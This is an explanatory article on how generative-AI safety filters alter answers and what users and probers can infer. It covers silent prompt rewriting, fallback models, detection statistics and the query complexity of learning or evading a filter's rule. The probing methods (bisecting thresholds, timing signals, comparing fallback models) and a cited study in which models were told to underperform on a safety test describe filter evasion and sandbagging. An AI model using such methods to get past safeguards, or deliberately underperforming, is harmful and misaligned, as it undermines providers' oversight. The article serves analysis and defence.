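# Whether users can detect altered answers from a generative model, and what those answers reveal about its filter

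## What a filter can return and what the user can observe

Generative AI models produce text, images or video in response to a written request, and the companies that offer them usually add filters. A filter, also called a safeguard or guardrail, is any component that inspects a request or an answer and can change what the user receives. Providers use filters to block outputs such as working malware or likenesses of real politicians. Each time a filter acts is called a firing, and an answer changed by a firing is an altered answer. Some firings are false positives, meaning that the request should have received a normal answer.

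Some altered answers come with a notice. Others look like ordinary answers, so a user who gets a poor reply may not know whether the model did badly or a filter intervened. Attackers send many requests to learn what triggers the filter, a practice known as probing, and some hope to find out what data it protects. What users and attackers can learn depends partly on what the provider returns and partly on accompanying evidence such as response times, error codes and logs.

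### Where a filter can act

A filter can act on the request, inside the model while it writes or draws, or on the finished answer. DALL·E 3, the image generator OpenAI launched in October 2023, had filters at all three points. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the system checked the user's request before it reached the image model, using word blocklists and classifiers (smaller models trained to sort material into permitted and forbidden). Another classifier examined every finished image and could block it. If that classifier labeled an image sexually suggestive, the system could also send the prompt back to the image model with a special flag, which made the model avoid anything likely to trigger the classifier again while drawing.

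Text services have similar arrangements. Microsoft runs both the request and the model's reply through a set of classifiers on Azure, its cloud platform. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, also has classifiers that can cut off an answer partway, as its *Handle streaming refusals* explains. Someone watching the text arrive word by word then sees roughly where the answer stopped, which a filter on finished answers would not reveal. *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), mentions a proposal to filter videos during generation so that the service does not waste computing time on videos it will discard.

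A model may also decline a request because its developer trained it to, with no filter involved. This refusal can look the same to the user as one from a filter.

### The possible responses, from most to least open

The most open response is a visible refusal, which lets the user see that the service declined the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program that sends Claude a forbidden request gets back an empty answer and the status "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. When a refusal fits none of the named categories, the category and the explanation are left empty.

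Blank or blurred output is slightly less open, because the user can see that something is missing but not why. An image generator might return a black square instead of a picture, for example, and a technical fault could look much the same. The equivalent in text is a stock sentence. Alt and colleagues include replacing harmful output with a standard harmless output among their countermeasures.

A fallback passes the flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model, and the provider may or may not tell the user. Anthropic's most capable public models, the Fable series, have strict filters for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when one of these filters fires in the Claude apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply showing which model wrote it.

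ChatGPT used silent fallback in September 2025, when OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to another model in the middle of a chat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users got no notification. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users could therefore find out about a switch only if they thought to ask.

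The service can also rewrite the request before the model receives it, or the answer afterwards, without telling the user. For example, a user who asks DALL·E 3 for a picture of a named head of state gets a generic politician.

In silent degradation, the provider deliberately lowers the quality of an answer without telling the user. Alt and colleagues describe one such defence against model theft, where a rival tries to copy a model by collecting its answers. Thieves' requests tend to cover a different spread of material from honest customers' requests, so the system measures each customer's spread and adjusts the usefulness of its answers accordingly. Anthropic also planned unannounced limits of this kind for some requests to Claude Fable 5, but Willison and others later reported that the company would make them visible.

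The least open response is a decoy, a harmless answer made to look like the forbidden one so that an attacker believes the attempt succeeded. For example, someone who asks for malware might receive plausible code that does nothing. Researchers have tried decoys in experiments.

This ordering can vary by product, because the same measure can be disclosed in one and silent in another. In February 2026 OpenAI was sending suspicious requests for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that the request logs named the model that answered, while on-screen notices had appeared only in a test version of one program. For a few days, most users received no notice of the switch, though anyone who opened a log could see it.

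### Hidden rewriting of image prompts

Image generators offer the best-documented case of rewriting, and users found it before the company described it in detail. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that, in the summer of 2022, users of DALL·E 2 noticed that words such as "black" and "female" seemed to be added to their prompts. OpenAI had just announced a technique for making its pictures of people more diverse. One user, Andy Baio, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian" on them. He concluded that OpenAI was appending such words to some prompts, but not all.

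The practice became official with DALL·E 3. ChatGPT rewrote each request before passing it on. It added detail to improve the pictures, specified the ethnicity or gender of people the user had not described, replaced brand names with generic terms and removed the names of public figures. In one example from OpenAI, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and the rewrite kept the floral shirt and the ukulele. A request for a picture in the style of a living artist instead triggered an open refusal.

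OpenAI ran 500 prompts from its early trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them, and the image component refused another 29.0 percent. About 0.7 percent still produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5 percent or so produced pictures without one. Silent rewriting therefore affected at most about 36.5 percent of the prompts in this test. The true share was probably lower, since these prompts came from real use and were less explicit about whom to depict.

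Sometimes the rewriting was visible in the picture. When asked for a scene of tiny potato kings ruling a land of potato farms, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd of potato citizens. OpenAI published the result as an example of a rewrite that went too far.

Eryk Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, named the practice of secretly changing users' prompts after the shadow ban, in which a social network lets people post but hides their posts from everyone else. He granted that secrecy helps prevent people from getting around the changes, because they cannot adjust to something they do not know is happening. But most independent research on closed models involves trying prompts and studying the results, so secrecy also obstructs the search for bias. He added that ordinary users may become frustrated or paranoid, wondering whether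 the company is censoring them.

Developers were better placed than people using the app to see the rewriting, because the API, the interface through which a customer's own program sends requests, returned the rewritten prompt alongside the image. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* both state that developers could not switch the rewriting off. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, but OpenAI's *Image generation* describes the same automatic revision for OpenAI's newer image models, with the revised prompt returned in the same field.

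The system rewrote every prompt, so a rewrite was not a sign that it had applied a safety rule. In Microsoft's example, the unobjectionable request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph about sunset hues, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. To find signs of a safety rule, a developer had to look for particular words missing from the rewritten prompt.

### What a response can give away

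An altered answer can reveal that the filter fired, something about the rule the filter uses to decide, or the data the filter exists to protect, such as a list of names, a copyrighted text or a set of private records. These are separate leaks rather than degrees of one, because a response can expose the data without revealing the rule.

Azure has an optional filter that looks for program code matching code in public repositories, the online collections where programmers share their work. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* lists what a developer gets back, which is whether the filter detected a match, whether it blocked the code, and a citation with the address and licence of a repository that contains the snippet. The developer can use the citation to find an example of the protected material, but nothing in the response shows how long or how close a match has to be. Microsoft includes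 the citation to help customers respect the licence, and the repository is already public. A filter protecting hospital records could not return a similar citation, because it would direct users to private material.

When the system removes Kim Jong-un's name from a prompt, a developer who reads the rewritten prompt can tell that the system intervened and that the name triggered the change. The developer cannot tell whether the name was on a blocklist or a language model followed a general instruction about politicians, and so cannot say which other names the system would remove.

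Part of a filter's rule may be public before the filter is ever triggered. Anthropic lists the subjects that trigger the filters on its Fable models, including exploit building, virology and the design of AI accelerator chips. From that list, a user can tell why a question about toxins went to another model. Someone probing the filter wants to know more precisely where routine security work ends and offensive work begins.

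### The ordinary user and the prober

An ordinary user sends one request, typically through an app, and sees the text or image that comes back, how long it took, and any notice that comes with it. The user has no second answer to compare it with. Even a clear notice can be puzzling, because the filters on Claude check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic warns that material the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

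A prober can send many requests, often from many accounts and usually through the API. Repetition makes weak hints, such as response time, usable as evidence. According to Anthropic, when a Claude model declines before writing anything and the service retries on another model, the wait for the first word of a streamed answer includes the failed attempt. Heavy traffic could equally explain a single delay, but a difference that persists over hundreds of requests is harder to attribute to chance.

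One user can infer little from a model's speed alone, as the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex shows. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying user wrote that the model became much slower one afternoon and began to feel different. He turned on the program's logs, which listed GPT-5.2. He was right about the rerouting, but the slowness alone would not have proved it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user had complained that the new model was about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that the cause was launch-day load.

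Codes and labels in the API carry more information than the text of a reply. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure reports a category, such as violence or self-harm, and a severity on a four-step scale from safe to high, so a developer learns both whether the filter reacted and how strongly. Some text services also offer token probabilities, which are the numbers the model assigned to each word or fragment of a word when choosing what to write next. A substitute model would usually assign different numbers even if it chose the same words. Chat apps normally don't show users these codes, labels or probabilities.

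Users and probers can both read the documentation, but a prober can do more with it. Anthropic names the models that take over from Fable, currently Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anyone with API access can ask those models the same question and compare the answers.

Providers know that probing a filter takes many prompts, and several of their measures target that volume. Alt and colleagues suggest capping the number of prompts and temporarily blocking users whose requests the filters keep stopping. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those for biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, so most honest users don't pay for the filter's mistakes. OpenAI acts when suspicious cybersecurity activity across a customer's whole traffic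 passes a threshold, and Anthropic has begun to consider signals of how much it trusts an account. Under either policy, the provider can treat the same prompt differently depending on who sends it and what that customer has sent before, so a prober who compares results across accounts is no longer testing one fixed rule.

After a Claude conversation has fallen back to another model once, the API can send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. According to Anthropic, these replies name the model that wrote them but carry no marker of a new refusal. A prober who counts each of these replies as a new refusal will overestimate how often the filter fires.

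## Theory: how many answers it takes to notice an alteration

To tell whether a filter changed an answer, a user needs some idea of what the model would have answered without it. This is hard because a generative model can answer the same request differently each time. Statisticians handle such problems by comparing two probability distributions. Here, one describes the model's answers to some kind of request without the filter, and the other describes its answers to the same requests after the filter has altered them. Detection means working out which distribution the observed answers came from.

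### What one answer can show

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the distributions of normal and altered answers are. The two kinds of answer may differ in how often they have a given property, such as containing a bug or having fewer than a hundred words, and TV is the largest such difference over all possible properties. If P is the distribution of normal answers and Q that of altered ones, TV is the largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A), where A is a set of answers. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

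TV also limits how well anyone can judge a single answer. Suppose the chance that the filter fired is exactly one half. Any test amounts to choosing a set A and declaring "altered" when the answer falls inside it. The user is right with probability Q(A) if the filter fired and 1 − P(A) if it did not, which averages to

½ × Q(A) + ½ × (1 − P(A)) = ½ × (1 + Q(A) − P(A)).

The best A is the set of all answers that are more probable under Q than under P. For this set, Q(A) − P(A) equals TV, so the best possible test is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the same result as an error rate, (1 − TV)/2.

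Few users know the full distributions, but many can run a check, such as whether a program works or a sum is correct. Suppose normal answers pass the check 90% of the time and altered ones 70%. The TV between the results is then 0.2, and the best test on one answer is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If altered answers pass 88% of the time, the best test is right only 51% of the time. An expert who reads the whole answer may do better, because the texts can differ in ways the check does not measure.

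### How evidence adds up

In the 90% and 70% example, a failed check is three times as likely to come from an altered answer as from a normal one (30% against 10%), so it triples the odds of alteration. A passed check multiplies the odds by 70/90, or about 0.78. If the user checks ten independent answers and three fail, the product of these factors, called the likelihood ratio, is 3³ × (70/90)⁷, or about 4.6. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that a test based on this ratio makes the fewest errors on average, and that its error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

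TV is less convenient for many answers because no simple rule gives the TV for a whole series from the TV for one answer. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) therefore uses a related measure, the Hellinger divergence. For a pass-or-fail check, this equals 1 minus the square root of the product of the two pass rates, minus the square root of the product of the two failure rates. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the divergence. The divergence is about 0.033 for pass rates of 90% and 70%, and about 0.0005 for 90% and 88%, so the smaller gap should take about 65 times as many answers to detect.

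An actual count depends on which errors the user will tolerate. Suppose the user knows the 90% baseline, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and accepts a 10% chance of missing a real alteration. Over n answers, the observed pass rate follows roughly a bell curve. The false-alarm limit puts the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations below 90%, and the miss limit puts it 1.282 standard deviations above 70%. Both distances have to fit into the gap between the two rates:

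1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) + 1.282 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) = 0.9 − 0.7

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.458) / 0.2)² ≈ 29.2,

so about 30 checked answers are enough. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same bell-curve approximation for detecting a change in the proportion of defective products. The approximation is slightly optimistic for small samples. An exact calculation gives 33 answers, with the alarm at seven or more failures.

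If altered answers pass 88% of the time, the same calculation becomes

n = ((1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.325) / 0.02)² ≈ 2,070.

A gap one tenth as wide therefore takes about 70 times as many answers. Someone probing a service through its API could check that many in an afternoon with a program. A person who checks 20 answers a week would need about two years.

An overall pass rate of 88% can also arise when the filter alters only one answer in ten and those answers pass 70% of the time. To a user who sees only passes and failures, a strong alteration of a few random answers looks the same as a weak alteration of all of them. Other evidence can separate the two cases. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) shows that the limit on detecting a small group of unusual observations depends on the likelihood ratio at results that ordinary observations seldom produce. So a few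 altered answers are easier to find if they fail in a way that normal answers almost never do.

### Starting from a low base rate

The one-answer calculation assumed even odds that the filter had been triggered, but most users should start with much lower odds. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that its planned silent limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

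At that rate, the filter alters 30 of every 100,000 answers. If ordinary answers fail a check 10% of the time and altered ones 50%, then 9,997 ordinary answers and 15 altered ones fail. The chance that the filter altered any given failed answer is therefore 15/10,012, or about 0.15%. A failure makes alteration about five times as likely as it was before the check, but still very unlikely.

The same failure justifies a much stronger suspicion if the user already had reason to suspect the filter, for example because the request concerned a subject on the provider's published list. If that user's prior odds are one to one, a failure raises them to five to one, a probability of about 83%.

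Repeated failures can make alteration likely even if it was improbable at first. If the filter alters either all of a user's requests or none of them, and the failures are independent, five failures in a row raise the probability of alteration from 0.03% to about 48%, and a sixth raises it to about 82%.

An average rate is a poor starting point when the filter alters only a few users' requests. Anthropic expected its limits to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations received all the alterations and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would alter 30% of their requests, and one failure would raise the probability of alteration to about 68%. If they were large customers sending 1% of the traffic, the filter would alter 3% of their requests, and one failure would raise the probability to about 13%. For everyone else, a failure would be no evidence of alteration.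 The average rate of 0.03% would apply to almost nobody, and users who cannot tell which group they belong to cannot calculate the odds properly.

Something the filter adds can be much easier to notice than something it removes. Pensia and colleagues consider two distributions, one of which never produces a certain result while the other produces it with a small probability. Suppose a stock phrase appears in a tenth of altered answers and in no normal ones. A user whose answers the filter is altering has a 90% chance of seeing the phrase within 22 answers, and one sighting proves that answers are being altered, however rare alteration is. If instead the phrase appears in a tenth of normal answers and the filter always removes it, a user who starts with a 0.03% estimate of the chance that their answers are being altered would need 77 answers in a row without the phrase to raise that estimate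 to 50%.

### No trusted baseline

All of these counts assume that the user knows how often unaltered answers pass. In practice, the user usually has to estimate this rate from earlier answers, which vary by chance and may include altered ones. Even if none of them were altered, the number of answers needed more than doubles.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* covers the case where the user knows each distribution only roughly. To be safe, the user has to design the test for the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart among those consistent with what they know. If each pass rate is known only to within three percentage points, a user comparing 90% with 70% has to plan for 87% against 73%. If the rates are 90% and 88%, the two ranges overlap, so the normal and altered rates could be the same.

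| What the user knows | Answers needed if altered ones pass 70% | Answers needed if altered ones pass 88% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact baseline of 90% | 30 | 2,070 |
| A baseline estimated from earlier answers | 67 earlier and 67 new | 4,190 earlier and 4,190 new |
| Each pass rate to within 3 points | 65 | No number is enough |

The counts in this table use the same error limits as before, 5% false alarms and 10% misses.

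Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much an earlier record of a model's results helps an auditor detect altered answers. They told models to be extremely cautious on a safety test, either on every question or only on some. Without an earlier record, the auditor looked for improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This method wrongly flagged 10% of untouched models. It caught at least 90% of the runs in which the model was told to be cautious on only some questions, but only 35% of those in which it was told to be cautious on all of them, because a uniform change can look like a different level of ordinary ability. When the auditor compared the model's score on 40 questions with its historical score, the detection rate for uniform changes rose to 84%. But these models were following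 a simple instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

For the same reason, a customer would struggle to notice if a service silently degraded every answer from the first day. The customer would have no better answers to compare them with and might conclude that the model was mediocre.

### Model updates and related answers

A record of past answers also loses value when the provider changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a comparison between a model's outputs at two dates. Such a test can show that something changed but not why, because a safety update, a compressed model that costs less to run or a misconfigured server could all produce the same result.

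Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 70% of faulty answers and 90% of the others passed a check, a user who knew the normal pass rate would need to check about 840 answers to notice a fault of that size.

The counts also depend on each answer being independent evidence. Answers about the same software, or from the same long conversation, tend to succeed or fail together. If a user checks 30 answers in three batches of ten, and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 answers carry about as much information as five or six independent ones. Six failures in a row may come from a single misunderstanding early in a conversation, and if so, they should not raise a sceptical user's estimate from 0.03% to 82%.

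Correlation can help if the user plans for it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions before and after a technical change and looked only at the questions whose result had flipped. Looking only at these questions removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. If the model is no worse, flips from right to wrong are as likely as flips from wrong to right. With about 20,000 questions, the method detected a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points.

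Kübler and colleagues also found that 1.3% to 2.8% of results flipped when they reran the same model or changed only the hardware or software running it. An identically worded question that worked yesterday and fails today is therefore weak evidence of an alteration.

Well-chosen questions reduce the number of answers needed to notice an alteration. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues found 5,604 whose result never changed over ten slightly randomised runs. Such questions cost money and do almost nothing to help detect a decline. Chauvin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. When a model has two equally likely first words for its reply and runs with almost no randomness, even a tiny change to the model can shift its choice towards one of them.

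These methods suit cases where a provider replaces the model for everyone. A filter that acts only on certain subjects doesn't alter the answers to neutral test questions, so a user could run thousands of them and find nothing. To detect such a filter, the test questions have to resemble the requests that trigger it, and their answers have to be checkable.

### Results the user cannot check

For some tasks the user has no reliable check. Someone who asks for a marketing plan or a summary of an unfamiliar field may accept good and mediocre answers equally often. The total variation distance between the user's recorded results for the two kinds of answer is then zero, so more answers do not help, even if an expert could tell the texts apart at once.

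Imperfect checks fall in between. Suppose the user misjudges one in five passing answers and one in five failing answers. True pass rates of 90% and 70% then appear as 74% and 62%, and the number of answers needed rises from about 30 to about 126. For true pass rates of 90% and 88%, it rises from about 2,070 to about 11,600.

A check can also be too slow or expensive to repeat many times. Anthropic's planned limits covered work on training large models, where properly testing a piece of advice may require a costly training run. A research group might run only a few such tests, too few to detect anything but a severe decline in quality.

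### Can a checkable cost stay hidden?

If an alteration causes extra failures that the user can check for, it cannot stay hidden forever, provided that the baseline failure rate is known, the answers are independent and the alteration continues at a constant rate. Under these conditions, the extra failures eventually add up enough to be noticed.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains such a test as a series of bets. A bettor stakes money on each new observation at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed, and reinvests the proceeds. If nothing has changed, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The user can therefore check the total after every answer and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above 5%.

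In the 90% and 70% example, each failure triples the money and each pass multiplies it by 7/9. With normal answers the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. With altered answers the total tends to grow by about 17% per answer, and it reaches $20 after 20 to 27 answers on average. If altered answers pass 88% of the time, a similar bet grows by about 0.2% per answer and takes roughly 1,400 to 1,500 answers on average to reach $20.

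A provider could avoid this result by altering a smaller and smaller share of answers. Research on hidden radio signals shows how many it could still alter unnoticed. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) considers a listener who knows the average level of background noise and wants to know whether someone is transmitting. Random variation in the total noise over n observations grows in proportion to √n, so a sender can hide an amount of signal that grows at the same rate, but no faster.

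The same reasoning applies to failed answers. Out of 10,000 normal answers, about 1,000 fail, with a standard deviation of 30. If the filter alters 100 answers at random and the altered answers pass 70% of the time, it adds about 20 failures, well within ordinary variation. For a million answers, the standard deviation is 300, and altering 1,000 adds about 200 failures. The filter can hide ten times as many alterations among a hundred times as many answers, so the share it can alter undetected drops from 1% to 0.1%. If a user never stops checking, the filter can stay hidden only if this share keeps falling slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of answers so far.

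A known baseline therefore limits how much checkable harm a provider can hide, though the user may still miss some alterations. The limit is weaker when the baseline changes. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) adds a second transmitter whose noise changes unpredictably from one period to the next, which lets the sender transmit at constant power indefinitely without reliable detection. If the background noise is unknown but steady, the sender loses this advantage, because the listener can learn the noise level during quiet periods. Frequent unannounced model updates could have the same effect as the second transmitter, since a normal pass rate measured carefully one month might no longer apply the next.

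Users can detect an alteration sooner by pooling their results. A hundred people who each checked 21 answers would together have enough to detect a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 88%, provided the filter affected them all equally. Pooling works badly against a filter that targets a few users. If the filter altered every answer to one of the hundred people, and that person's pass rate fell from 90% to 70%, the pooled rate would fall only to 89.8%. The group would need about 194,000 checked answers to detect the change, while the affected person could detect it alone with about 30.

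## Theory: how much of a filter's rule its responses give away

A prober has to combine many responses to learn a filter's rule, and information theory limits how quickly they can learn it. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A request that shows only whether the filter fired yields at most one bit.

One yes-or-no signal sorts the possible rules into two groups, and n signals sort them into at most 2ⁿ. Picking out one rule among N therefore takes at least log₂ N signals in the worst case. A blocklist drawn from 1,000 names could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, so no method is guaranteed to find the whole list with fewer than 1,000 signals.

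Most requests yield less than one bit about the filter's rule. If the prober expects the filter to fire with probability p, a request yields −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which reaches one bit only when p is one half. At the 0.03% rate Anthropic expected for its planned silent limits, a request picked at random yields about 0.004 bits, so a prober would need at least 250 such requests to gather one bit.

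The one-bit bound holds only if the response shows nothing beyond whether the filter fired. A four-level severity score can carry two bits, and a rewritten prompt can carry more because it may show which word caused the change.

### One threshold

Suppose a filter gives every request a score between 0 and 1 and fires when the score exceeds a secret threshold. Suppose also that the prober can choose a request with any score and can always tell whether the filter fired. The answer to a request that scores 0.5 shows which half of the scale contains the threshold, and the answer to a request in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter. Ten answers narrow it to an interval 1/1,024 wide, and twenty narrow it to about one millionth of the scale.

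Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) show in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that narrowing an interval of width G to width η takes log₂(G/η) answers, rounded up, and that no method does better in the worst case. The one-bit bound gives the same count. For example, telling a thousand equal intervals apart takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, and so ten answers.

### Rules with many features

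Real filters weigh many features of a request at once. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied linear classifiers, which many spam filters used at the time. A linear classifier gives each feature, such as a word in an email, a numerical weight and fires when the weighted sum passes a threshold. They asked how many answers an attacker needs to find a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the one the attacker wanted to send. For continuous features, they proved that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible change with a number of answers that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the rule's description. Doubling the number of features then multiplies the number of answers by a roughly constant factor, whereas exponential growth would square it.

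Some rules are much harder to probe. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that blocks every possible message except two. An attacker who knows one of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or a brute-force search. With just 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible messages. Because the filter blocks almost every message, each answer carries almost no information.

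Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to filters whose blocked region is convex, meaning that any point between two blocked points is also blocked. For D features, every method needs at least D answers in the worst case. How many answers are enough depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. Suppose there are 100 features, and the attacker knows the size of the smallest change that gets past the filter to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to know it to within a factor of two. If size is the sum of the changes to each feature, 800 answers are always enough, but if it is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the worst case takes at least 1.3 million.

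These counts are for finding one request that passes. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many answers, but Nelson and colleagues stress that an attacker does not need the whole boundary. A provider could therefore keep most of its rule secret and still fail to stop someone who wants only one request to pass.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows more generally that if a provider can efficiently learn a kind of rule from examples, a prober can efficiently learn a close copy from the filter's decisions. The prober's task is easier than the provider's because some rule of that kind fits the filter's decisions perfectly, whereas there may be none that perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

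A copy is "close" here if it agrees with the filter on nearly all requests of the kind the prober collected. When the filter rarely fires, a copy can meet this standard while revealing nothing about the rule. For example, if a filter fires on 0.03% of traffic, a copy that never fires agrees with it 99.97% of the time.

The theory also gives probers advantages that few probers have in practice. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them and always sees the correct signal. They acknowledge that real attackers may see noisy or partial responses, and that a query has to be a real object, such as an email, rather than a list of numbers. Their filter also never changes, whereas a provider can update a filter or suspend an account. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries it would take to probe a modern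 text filter.

### Hiding or randomising the signal

A provider can make each answer less informative by altering answers silently. The prober then has to guess whether the filter fired, and the total variation distance limits how accurate that guess can be. A prober who guesses right 70% of the time is in much the same position as one who is told whether the filter fired but is told wrongly, at random, 30% of the time.

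If the provider flips the signal afresh for every request, the prober can repeat a request and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Here the expected share of correct signals is 0.7, and the majority can mislead only if the actual share falls to 0.5 or lower, a gap of 0.2. For n repetitions,

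probability of a misleading majority ≤ exp(−2 × n × 0.2²) = exp(−0.08n).

This falls to 1% when n is ln(100)/0.08, or about 57.6, so 58 repetitions recover one signal with 99% confidence. The inequality overestimates the number needed, which is 31 by exact calculation.

To be 99% sure of all ten signals in the threshold example, the prober can allow each a 0.1% chance of error. The same inequality then gives 87 repetitions per signal, or 870 answers instead of ten. Cleverer methods might need fewer, but a signal that is flipped 30% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits, so reliably locating the threshold takes at least about 84 answers. Fresh noise therefore makes probing slower and easier to notice, but doesn't prevent it.

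Survey researchers have used the same kind of noise since the 1960s, under the name randomised response. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), which describes a system Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, illustrates the method with a survey that asks whether people belong to the Communist party. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads, a second flip decides the answer. Respondents therefore give the true answer 75% of the time, and anyone who answers "yes" can deny that it was true.

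Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published results reveal about any one person, measures this protection. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can change the odds between two possible truths. The survey's privacy loss is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, and that of a signal flipped 30% of the time is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

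Each separate answer about the same fact multiplies the odds again, so the privacy losses add up. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) call this property composition in *Differential Privacy*. Ten fresh signals about one request have a total privacy loss of up to 8.5, and if all ten agree, they shift the odds by a factor of about 4,800. Erlingsson and colleagues give a more extreme example from the coin survey, in which one person answers 100 times and says "yes" 75 times. The chance that the truth is "no" is then about 1 in 10²⁴.

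Their remedy is to draw the noise once, store the noisy answer and reuse it. If a filter does this, repeating a request always returns the same signal, whether it is right or wrong. The privacy loss stays at 0.85 however often the prober repeats the request, and a prober who starts with even odds never becomes more than 70% sure.

Fixed noise protects hidden facts less well when they are related. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of people who report their age in days every day. The true value changes each day, so each report gets new noise, but the values are so closely related that the reports together would eventually reveal the age. A filter's decisions on similar requests are also related.

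Randomised response was also designed to let researchers learn about a population while hiding individual members' answers. Similarly, fixed noise can hide the filter's decision on one request and still expose its general policy. If the filter would fire on a share f of requests about some subject, a prober sees it fire on a share 0.3 + 0.4f of them and can solve for f. With 1,000 different requests, the estimate would usually be within eight percentage points of the true share. Fixed noise is therefore better suited to protecting a single fact, such as whether a particular patient is in a database, than to hiding which subjects a filter restricts. To protect such a fact, the provider would have to attach the noise to the patient's record, not to the wording of each request.

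### The price of noise

Adding noise to survey answers does not harm the respondent, but a filter's signal is often its decision to answer or refuse, so flipping it means refusing innocent requests and answering forbidden ones. The table below shows the effect on 100,000 requests, of which 30 are forbidden, for a filter that would otherwise make no mistakes.

| Share of signals flipped | Repetitions that guarantee 99% confidence in one signal | Innocent requests refused | Forbidden requests answered |
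|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 9,997 | 3 |
| 30% | 58 | 29,991 | 9 |
| 40% | 231 | 39,988 | 12 |

Few providers would refuse 30,000 innocent requests just to make a prober repeat each question 58 times. A provider could instead add only false refusals, so that no forbidden request gets through. But then any normal answer proves that the filter allows the request. If the provider falsely refuses 30% of the time, an acceptable request has less than a 1% chance of being refused four times in a row, so the prober needs only four repetitions instead of 58.

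A less disruptive option is to randomise only the notice and let the filter treat every request correctly. Some honest users would get false warnings, and others would get altered answers without a warning. The prober could also ignore the notice and examine the answers, so randomising the notice helps only to the extent that altered answers are hard to recognise.

Vorobeychik and Li examined a milder kind of randomness, in which the provider switches at random between two filters. If the filters disagree on a fraction Δ of requests and the provider uses one of them with probability p, the prober's best copy is wrong on a fraction Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of requests. For example, if the filters disagree on 10% of requests and the provider is equally likely to use either one, the best copy is wrong on 5% of requests.

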